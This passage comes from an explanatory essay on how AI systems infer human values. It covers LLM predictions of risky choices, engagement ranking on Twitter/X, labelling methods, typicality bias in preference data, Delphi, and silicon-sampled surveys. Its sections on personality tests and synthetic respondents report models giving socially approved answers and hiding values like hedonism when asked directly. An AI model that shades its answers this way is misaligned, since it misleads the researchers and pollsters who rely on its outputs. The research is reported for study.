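After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always take the bet with the higher expected value, but people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When it had to answer immediately, its predictions were less rational than people's choices, so the assumption of rationality seems to come from the reasoning. Asking for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble didn't make the predictions match people's choices any better. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people actually chose.

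Two features of the design probably exaggerate the contrast. The prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to telling the model to calculate expected value. After reasoning, the models also gave one answer for everybody, while the human figures were percentages. Even if most people had picked the better bet every time, differences in the size of the majority would have kept the correlation between their choices and expected value below 1. But neither feature explains why the models' predictions matched expected value so much better than they matched people's choices.

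For the other half of the study, Liu and colleagues borrowed an experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices by another person according to how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over a bag of two others is strong evidence, while taking it when nothing else is on offer is no evidence. The language models compared the choices two at a time, for a total of 1,081 pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and about 0.95 with that of a rational model, which infers values by assuming that choices follow the Boltzmann formula. With electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation with people's ranking was 0.87.

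People don't choose very rationally, but they interpret other people's choices as if those people did, and GPT-4o's interpretations match theirs. This may be why overly rational simulations look convincing. Someone judging whether a simulated choice seems human will compare it with how they expect others to choose, which is more rationally than people actually do.

The television viewer shows how assuming that conduct matches values can produce both errors. Suppose a model is told that switching off is worth 2 units more to the viewer than watching, but assumes that the viewer has no systematic bias. With k = 1, the formula predicts that they will switch off on 88% of evenings, but they do so on only 27%. The model makes the idealising error by predicting the behaviour the viewer approves of. If the same model is given only the 27% figure, it infers that the viewer prefers to keep watching,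 which is the common-is-good error.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated only part of this. The gambles show that models mispredict what people do, but the bias is towards rationality, not approval. The experiment with sweets shows that models assume rationality when they infer preferences, but it doesn't show that their inferences are wrong, because nobody compared them with what the choosers wanted.

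Newer models also don't always choose rationally. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on 140,000 questions about choosing between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade as when it presented the purchase as routine. People's choices shift in the same direction, and a leading theory is that people in a mood for a treat care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both more concern for quality and less concern for price. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably make the choices steadier or more like people's. These models were choosing for themselves, however, and a model that is easily swayed could still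 expect people to be rational.

### Clicks and considered judgements

Social media companies infer what users value from behaviour on a large scale. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts without knowing which list each came from.

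Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the political posts it chose lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so engagement didn't match stated preferences for political posts. But the small overall gain means that engagement is still some evidence of what people value.

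Later research on the same site, now called X, measured users' general values instead of asking about each post. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users on 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to select posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to respond to posts they disagree with. When a user replies angrily to a post, the algorithm shows them more posts like it.

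In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users set how much weight each value had in ranking their feeds, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young adults to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants judged their own feeds better and more satisfying than one designed for engagement. However, the researchers had left out the four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. Choosing news for someone else may also bring out higher standards than choosing it for oneself.

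Giving users what they say they want isn't always better for everyone else. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' own ratings, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because there were fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A quick rating is also not a considered judgement, and on reflection some of these users might want to hear more from people they disagree with.

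There is some evidence in favour of learning from behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised product rankings left customers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, though the gains were uneven. The experiment measured consumer surplus, which economists normally calculate from what people choose and pay, so the result partly depends on the assumption that choices reveal what is good for people.

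### What extra assumptions can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to systems built on no assumption beyond simplicity, but developers can also model known biases. Suppose a system is built on the assumption that the viewer counts the future at half its value, and it has data on their choices in both the morning and the evening. Let C be what the viewer loses by switching off and B what they gain. With k = 1, the morning choices imply that (B − C)/2 = 1, and the evening choices imply that B/2 − C = −1. The only solution is C = 4 and B = 6, so the system recovers both values correctly. This requires the correct strength of the bias and the further assumption that tomorrow matters as much as tonight.

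Inferring people's values from their behaviour depends heavily on getting their biases right. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people with various biases to compare a system that knew the bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the inferences far more than the biases themselves did. For example, one simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so they headed for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. The system that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the two rewards were about equally good. When the system knew the bias, irrational behaviour sometimes made values easier to infer.

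Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. Beshears and colleagues recommend giving extra weight to choices that people make actively, with experience or after training. When one company required new employees to choose whether to join its retirement plan, the enrolment rate was between the rates under automatic enrolment and under a default of not enrolling, and somewhat closer to the first. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees were mistakes. For social media, Milli and colleagues mention a method that counts passive behaviour, such as lingering, only as far as it predicts what users say they want.

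Companies may not have to give up much to do this. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment in which one feed gave less prominence to extremely active users and toxic posts. People saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform. However, the researchers decided in advance that toxic posts were bad and constructive conversation was good, rather than inferring what users valued.

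Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions may be enough to infer what people value from what they do. They note that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Assuming that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want would rule out the last row of the viewer's table. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers some mathematical support. It proves that a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong in many ways about how people choose and still learn what would be best for them, whereas one that assumes perfect choice has no such margin for error. But present bias like the viewer's falls outside that margin, because it reverses the order of the options.

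When different kinds of evidence agree, Beshears and colleagues think that governments and employers may offer advice that people are free to ignore. When the evidence conflicts, the researchers would leave the choice to the person. For the viewer, that could mean a service that asks each morning when to switch off and lets them change their mind in the evening.

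## How labels in preference data mix the familiar, the approved and the good

Asking people what they think is good avoids some of the problems of inferring it from what they do. Developers ask such questions on a large scale when they collect preference data and other training labels. But people's answers depend on exactly what they are asked, and developers sometimes treat answers to one question as answers to another.

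### Facts and verdicts

Suppose a school bans lunches that are high in sugar and wants software to spot violations in photographs. The developers could pay people to label which lunches are high in sugar, train a model on those labels and treat every sugary lunch as a violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that this approach gives different results from asking people which lunches break the rule, even though the two should logically give the same result.

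The researchers wrote four rules, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, and the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or short texts for each rule. For each item, twenty people answered a yes-or-no question about each feature without seeing the rule. If someone reported any of the three, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another twenty people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified their decision. The first method gives factual labels and the second gives normative labels, where "normative" means only that people judged the item against a rule.

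The factual labels produced more violations under all four rules. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. The choice of labeling method mattered most for borderline items. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people had often disagreed about.

The researchers tested whether the gap arises because people who know the rule understand the features differently, since a skirt can be short for an office and ordinary for a party. They told a third group what the labels were for, but not the rule, and a significant gap remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether someone broke a rule, because a wrong accusation might do harm in a way that wrongly calling a lunch sugary does not.

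Some of the gap could also arise because three questions give a person three chances to say yes by mistake. If people wrongly report each feature 10% of the time, they will report at least one in 27% of harmless lunches (1 − 0.9³). With the same error rate on a single question about the rule, they will condemn only 10% of them. One of the researchers' checks counts against this explanation. When people who knew the rule assessed the features before giving their verdict, the verdicts didn't change significantly, although a mistaken yes should have pushed them towards finding a violation.

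Models learn this gap, whatever causes it. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's verdicts on new items. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or discarding at least half of the training data.

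The developers treat the answer to a factual question as a value judgment. This mistake is similar to the common-is-good error but not the same, because neither kind of label records what people commonly do.

### Whose standard the annotator applies

A different distinction has confusingly similar names. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation "descriptive" when annotators give their own opinions and "prescriptive" when they apply a standard someone else has written. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive annotation.

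Sixty annotators, randomly divided into three groups, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Those who gave their personal view agreed 73.9% of the time on average, but their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, presumably because one label was much more common than the other. The group with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The group given only a short definition of hate speech did about the same as the first group (72.5% and 0.15), so those annotators seem to have relied on their own opinions.

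High agreement is evidence that people applied the same standard, but not that the standard was good. A company with clear guidelines for a terrible policy could get an equally high kappa.

Balagopalan and colleagues point out that both methods count as factual labelling in their scheme, because annotators judge whether a post is hateful rather than whether it breaks a rule. The table compares the two vocabularies.

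| Question to the annotator | Röttger and colleagues | Balagopalan and colleagues | What the answers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Descriptive | Factual | The annotator's own view |
| Does this post meet these criteria for hate speech? | Prescriptive | Factual | Whether the post fits a definition |
| Does this post break the forum's rule? | Not covered | Normative | A verdict under the rule |

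The first of these questions comes closest to measuring an injunctive norm, but only if the annotators are representative of some group. None of the questions measures a descriptive norm, which would require asking how often people post such things.

Preference data often comes from asking a judge only which of two responses is better. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build such data, distinguishes methods partly by how many qualities the judge considers. When the judge makes a single overall choice, one label combines all those qualities.

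### A preference for familiar text

Familiarity influences preference labels. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. They base this on older findings in psychology, such as that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to find a statement more believable when it is easy to read.

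To work out what this does to a model, they write the reward for a response x as

r(x) = r_true(x) + α log π0(x)

Here r_true(x) is how good the response really is, and π0(x) is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α measures how much judges favour typical text. As in the reward-tilt formula, training multiplies π0(x) by exp(r(x)/β). Substituting the new reward gives

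π*(x) ∝ π0(x) × exp(r_true(x)/β) × exp((α/β) log π0(x))

The last factor is just π0(x) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(x) ∝ π0(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x)/β)

Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. If α = β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their total, 0.52, turns the 60/40 split into 69/31. An exponent of 4 would give 84/16, and an exponent of 10 would give 98/2. Researchers call the extreme case mode collapse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same joke each time.

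The less typical answer can still become the more likely one if it is sufficiently better. Without the bias, it would need a quality advantage of 0.41β to become as likely as the more typical answer. With α = β, it needs twice as much, 0.81β.

The bias is in the judgements that the reward model is supposed to learn, so even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not remove it either.

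Text can be familiar even when the behaviour it describes is uncommon. "Try to keep it under two hours a day" is a familiar sentence about television, although the average American watches more. A judge who picks that sentence because it sounds right is rewarding an approved amount of television, and a model might learn to idealise from it. On another topic, the familiar text might be a joke about how nobody bothers to floss, which would push the model the other way. So typicality bias could contribute to either error, depending on what people usually write about the subject.

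### How strong the preference is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of responses that differed in typicality but not in quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They then tested whether people had rated the more predictable response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far above zero. A response one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

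Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A factually correct response can be rambling or garbled, and a base model will probably assign it a lower probability than a clear one. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing. The main regression also didn't control for length, and judges often favour longer responses.

The estimate and the formula also use different units. The formula uses the log probability of the whole response, summed over its tokens, but the estimate of 0.57 comes from the average per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the sum. If β is 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split into 94/6. With the units corrected, the exponent is 1.06 and the split becomes 61/39. Long responses often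 differ in probability by much more than 60 to 40, so even an exponent of 1.06 has some effect on them. But the HelpSteer result supports a mild preference for typical text much better than it supports the claim that this preference alone makes a model tell one joke over and over.

In four other preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred response was the more predictable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because they couldn't match these pairs for correctness, and good answers may be more predictable than bad ones. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result doesn't measure human taste.

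A preference for familiar text in preference data can't affect a model before it trains on that data. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories at each stage of post-training, and measured how surprising each story was to an outside base model. After training on example responses, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than those of its own base model, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After preference training, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%. By this measure, the whole drop in surprise came before preference training began. The later stories were more familiar to each family's final model, though, so preference training still changed the style.

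However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on examples can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias therefore seems to be one of several causes of mode collapse.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several responses together with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. Asking for the probabilities may contribute little to this gain. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 76.3% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions when told to list up to 100 answers, and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt.

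### Delphi

Training a model on a judge's taste in jokes does little harm, but training it on moral labels is more controversial. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi. A user types a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a verdict, in this case "It's bad".

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from a language model that already answered common-sense questions, which they trained on 1.7 million of crowdworkers' judgements of everyday situations. On situations it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, or 82.8% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Delphi can also take some account of context. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The public demonstration drew more than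 four million queries.

Delphi's verdicts mix several kinds of judgement. The model labels mowing the lawn with a mower "expected", throwing a metal ball "dangerous", and greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France but "rude" in Vietnam. "Normal" and "expected" can describe what people do, "rude" expresses disapproval, and "dangerous" is a warning. This mixture can produce clear mistakes, such as labelling eating with the left hand in India "normal" although many people there find it offensive.

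Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that some of these aren't moral judgements. For example, Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" if you are allergic to soy, which is good health advice but not an ethical judgement. Their main objection is that Delphi's developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right, but built a system that gives users verdicts on what is right. Survey results would show what share of a particular group disapproves of an act, whereas Delphi's output is just "It's wrong". They conclude that a system that generates moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, a point they also made in their earlier response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021).

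Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging opinions makes no sense as a way to find out what is right. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate because there is a true weight and individual errors cancel out. Moral errors needn't cancel. In parts of Europe a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, and surveying more people would only measure the prejudice more precisely. People also disagree about what is right, and although a survey ought to capture conflicting views, a system that gives moral instructions can't follow all of them. Finally, people change their moral views by arguing, but a user can't argue with the crowdworkers behind a verdict or hold anyone responsible for it.

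Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) answer some of this in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They present the 1.7 million judgements as the views of particular participants, most of them educated white Americans, and do not endorse the judgements as correct. They defend mixing morals with manners by citing psychologists who doubt that a coherent line separates the two. They agree that crowds share prejudices. Their solution draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that judgements about particular cases should help shape general principles and that principles should sometimes overrule the judgements. They built a hybrid version of Delphi in which rules such as "do not kill" can correct the learned verdicts, to deal with queries like "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

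This answers the objection about averages better than the one about telling people what is right. Someone still has to choose the principles, and a user who reads "It's wrong" still doesn't know whose opinion it is. Simply rewording the verdict as "Most of our annotators would call this wrong" would help, because that is a description, and it could be just as accurate. Talat and colleagues are right about the verdicts Delphi gives, but their conclusion is too strong if it also covers a system that reports whose judgement it is predicting.

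One of Jiang and colleagues' tests shows that Delphi is sensitive to the difference between "is" and "ought". They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements (about 105). With "should have" in place of "have", it disagreed with only 0.2% (about 16).

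Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned people's aspirations as well as the current state of the world. That makes it harder to count the original 105 disagreements as bias. A statement that begins "People from North Korea have the right" can be a claim about what their government allows, and disagreeing with that claim may be accurate. A test can't separate prejudice from accurate description unless its wording makes clear whether the model should judge what rights people have in practice or what rights they ought to have.

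### What accurate predictions of approval show

A model can also predict a number instead of a verdict, such as the average rating people would give an action on a scale from inappropriate to appropriate. This average measures an injunctive norm, so a model that predicts it accurately for new situations has learned something about what a group approves of.

Such a model could outperform every individual in the group without being wiser than any of them. Suppose each person's rating is the group's average for that situation plus a personal deviation, and that the averages and the deviations have equal variance. An individual's ratings would then correlate at about 0.71 with the group's averages, while a model that has learned the averages could get close to 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because the individuals are giving their own opinions while the model is predicting the averages.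 People would probably do better if they tried to predict the averages.

The average also hides disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 9, an average rating of 5 could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the group gives a 1 and the other half a 9. A model that predicts 5 is equally accurate in both cases, but a person who follows its advice would offend half the group only in the second.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most focus on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. They doubt that this adequately tests moral reasoning. A model's score depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. If people agree almost unanimously on nine scenarios out of ten, a model can score 90% by learning the obvious answers, even if it gets every difficult case wrong.

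Accurate predictions of approval also don't show that a model knows how people behave. A model could correctly predict that people disapprove of littering and still make the idealising error by assuming that visitors to the littered parking garage wouldn't drop their handbills.

### When a model supplies the labels

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models choose the better response, which can erase disagreement from the data. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that judges' choices follow the Boltzmann formula with k = 1. If 60% of people prefer response A, the reward model learns a reward difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But if a model judge correctly identifies which response most people prefer and picks it every time, the labels become 100% to 0%, and training keeps increasing the difference. A mild majority preference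 becomes something close to a rule, even though the judge was right about the majority. Developers could avoid this by recording the judge's estimated probability instead of its choice, provided that the estimate is accurate.

Model judges also have biases of their own. Earlier research cited by Nik Khah and Bahreini found that they favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from related models. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges score predictable text higher than human raters do. Post-training could therefore create a feedback loop if it makes a model's writing more predictable and also teaches the model, as a judge, to reward predictable writing.

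Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the second half of that loop with the same OLMo-2 and Zephyr models. At each stage of training, a model compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers measured its preference by the probability it gave each story, and controlled for length. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point higher than its base model's. The data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

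This result is reassuring but limited, because the models in both families have only 7 billion parameters and the study used only ten writing prompts. Each pair also combined stories from different stages of training, so the researchers couldn't separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for one stage's style. The result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because they measured the preferences of the people who labeled the data.

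The wording of the question mattered more than predictability. As a check, the researchers paired stories with copies that had the same words in random order. When they asked which text was better, every model chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When they asked which was more creative, the base models still did well, but all the trained models failed. One Zephyr model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

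Reward models are sensitive to wording too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on moral questions. On one set of questions about utilitarianism, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 when the prompt didn't fit the task, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when the instruction matched it. A low score may therefore mean that the question was unclear, not that the model has learned the wrong values.

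Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on, regardless of who labelled the data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. In response to positive prompts, the Llama-based models favoured words about agency (qualities like ambition and competence), while the Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, or warmth towards others. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave those words, even before any post-training. A developer who uses one of these reward models to choose between responses may therefore get some preferences that no annotator expressed.

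A clear advantage of model judges is that developers can give them written criteria, publish the criteria and run the same judge again after changing a sentence. This is prescriptive annotation in Röttger and colleagues' sense, and it makes the standard easier to criticise. But if a model misreads one of the criteria, it may repeat the mistake in every label, whereas separate annotators are more likely to make different mistakes. Balagopalan and colleagues' annotators were also all human, so their experiments don't establish whether a model would give the benefit of the doubt as people do.

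When a model such as GPT-4 picks one response over another, its label is at most a prediction of what people would prefer, not a record of anyone's approval. Developers can check that prediction only by asking some people.

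## Synthetic survey respondents who give the approved answer

Surveying people is slow and expensive, so some pollsters and social scientists now put their questions to language models. In this method, called silicon sampling, they tell a model to answer as a person with a given profile, known as a synthetic respondent, and repeat this for thousands of profiles. On sensitive topics, synthetic respondents often give more socially approved answers than real people do. This resembles the idealising error, although most of the questions are about opinions rather than behaviour, and a wish for approval is only one possible explanation.

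### From a profile to a poll

Silicon sampling began with GPT-3, a base model. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) started with real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of US voters. They turned each participant's answers about things such as race, age, party and church attendance into a short first-person description. They then added the start of a sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate's name.

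The profiles are necessary because the people who write online are not a cross-section of voters. Argyle and colleagues split the problem in two:

share voting Republican = Σ P(Republican | profile) × P(profile)

The model supplies how each group votes, and the survey supplies each group's share of voters. Suppose 30% of younger voters and 60% of older ones vote Republican, and a third of voters are young. The correct overall Republican share is 50%. If two thirds of the writers in the training text were young, a model without profiles might estimate 40%, even if it had learned exactly how each group votes.

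GPT-3's estimates of the Republican share of the two-party vote were close to the shares participants reported. It estimated 39.1% in 2012 (participants reported 40.4%), 43.2% in 2016 (47.7%) and 47.2% in 2020 (41.2%). The estimates were too low in the first two elections and too high in the third, so they show no steady political lean. GPT-3 matched the reported vote of 97% of strong partisans, but of only 53% to 62% of independents who leaned towards neither party.

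Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, created synthetic respondents without modelling each one on a real person. They counted how common each answer was for eight characteristics among the 5,441 respondents to the 2020 ANES, then drew a value for each characteristic separately. They wrote these values out as sentences ("I am 33 years old") and added a survey question with numbered options, and GPT-3.5 replied with a number. After 5,441 replies, they counted how many synthetic respondents had chosen each option. The poll took about an hour and cost 70 cents.

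On average, 57.4% of these synthetic respondents voted for Joe Biden, compared with 58.9% of the real ones. Drawing each characteristic separately produced some odd combinations, such as extremely liberal strong Republicans. Yet these invented profiles came closer to the real total than profiles copied from real respondents, which gave 55.6%. This should make researchers suspicious, because real combinations of characteristics should work at least as well if the model has learned how people vote. The breakdown by party suggests that the total was close because errors on the two sides largely cancelled out. Almost every synthetic Democrat voted for Biden (99.96%) and almost every synthetic Republican for Donald Trump (99.22%), while real partisans were less loyal.

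When Sun and colleagues asked synthetic respondents ten questions on political issues, their answers matched the survey on only one, about income inequality. For example, 90% of synthetic respondents said that growing racial diversity makes the United States a better place to live, against about 55% of real ones. Sun and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's training against harmful answers caused the mismatch.

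### Personality tests

Survey researchers have long known that people also tend to give answers others would approve of instead of accurate ones, which is called social desirability bias. To measure it, psychologists use statements that are too good to be true of most people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one of them: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Someone who agrees with many such statements is probably adjusting their other answers to win approval too.

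Models show the same tendency on personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha and colleagues gave models questions from a standard 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, and varied how many questions each model received. Once a model had enough questions to infer that it was taking a test, its scores moved towards the traits people admire, with more extraversion and less neuroticism. This happened with every model tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

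Salecha and colleagues showed that a language model's extraversion score depends on how much of the test the model has seen. This doesn't establish that the models lied about themselves, because nobody knows what a model's true score would be, if it has one. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reasonably concludes that these questionnaires may partly measure desirable responding instead of stable traits. According to a review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models avoid reporting values like hedonism when asked directly but reveal them when prompted indirectly.

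Silicon sampling has an advantage over these tests because real people have answered the same questions. Researchers can therefore check whether synthetic respondents give the approved answer more often than real people do.

### Measuring the gap

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, did this for the ten questions that Sun and colleagues used. They generated 5,441 synthetic respondents per question with each of three post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini. Five annotators, including Chapala, Mironov and Deng, decided which answer to each question was most socially desirable in the United States. The annotators initially agreed on seven of the ten questions, and on nine after discussion. The tenth, about the state of the economy, has no clearly approved answer.

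The researchers used two measures. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the real distribution P and the synthetic distribution Q with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It doesn't show which way the synthetic answers are off, so Chapala and colleagues added a signed desirability gap:

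D = desirable share among synthetic respondents − desirable share among real respondents

(For climate change, which has a five-point scale, they used the average position instead.) A positive gap means the model gives the approved answer too often.

Take same-sex marriage. About 70% of real respondents said that gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to marry, and the rest preferred civil unions or no legal recognition. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.288, so about 98% of its respondents must have chosen marriage. If every one of them had, the gap would be 0.30, the largest possible. The midpoint would then have 85% on marriage and half the real share on each other answer, which gives

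JSD = ½ [0.7 log₂(0.7/0.85) + 0.3 log₂ 2] + ½ log₂(1/0.85) ≈ 0.17

The actual divergence was 0.138, not far below that.

The table gives the gap for all nine questions. The second column shows how much more often real liberals gave the desirable answer than real conservatives did.

| Question | Liberals minus conservatives | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income inequality | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
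| Gun regulation | 0.58 | −0.33 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Health insurance | 0.56 | +0.42 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Climate change | 0.49 | −0.08 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Refugees | 0.47 | +0.42 | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.47 | +0.29 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| Racial diversity | 0.44 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.43 |
| Opioid addiction | 0.18 | +0.30 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Gender roles | 0.05 | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
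| Mean | | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.19 |

On average, all three models gave the approved answer more often than real people did, but there were large exceptions. For example, far fewer of Llama 3.1 8B's simulated respondents than real people wanted stricter gun laws. Llama 3.1 70B's mean gap is low partly because its positive and negative gaps cancel out. On several questions, it split its simulated respondents between the two opposing answers, while real people more often chose the neutral one.

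### Rewording the question

People answer more frankly when a survey promises anonymity or approaches a topic indirectly. Chapala and colleagues tested whether similar changes to the prompt would make language models give the approved answer less often.

The first version described the respondent in the third person and asked what "this respondent" would think, instead of "Do you think...?". It also used more neutral wording for four of the questions. Another version reversed the question, for example by asking about keeping refugees out instead of letting them in. The remaining two kept the original question and added an instruction. One told the model to value logic and objectivity, and the other promised that nobody would judge its answers and asked for sincerity.

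Because the third-person version combined several edits, the researchers also tested third-person framing on its own. The table gives the average change in the size of the gap, where a negative number is an improvement. An asterisk means the 95% interval across questions excludes zero.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person framing only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
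| Third person and neutral wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Promise of no judgement | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Third-person framing was the most reliable remedy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reliably reduced both the bias and the divergence, which no other change did for any model. On same-sex marriage, it brought that model's respondents to within 10 points of the real share and cut the divergence from 0.138 to 0.029. But the model's average absolute gap started at 0.314, and most of the bias remained. With Llama 3.1 70B, the framing made the results slightly worse.

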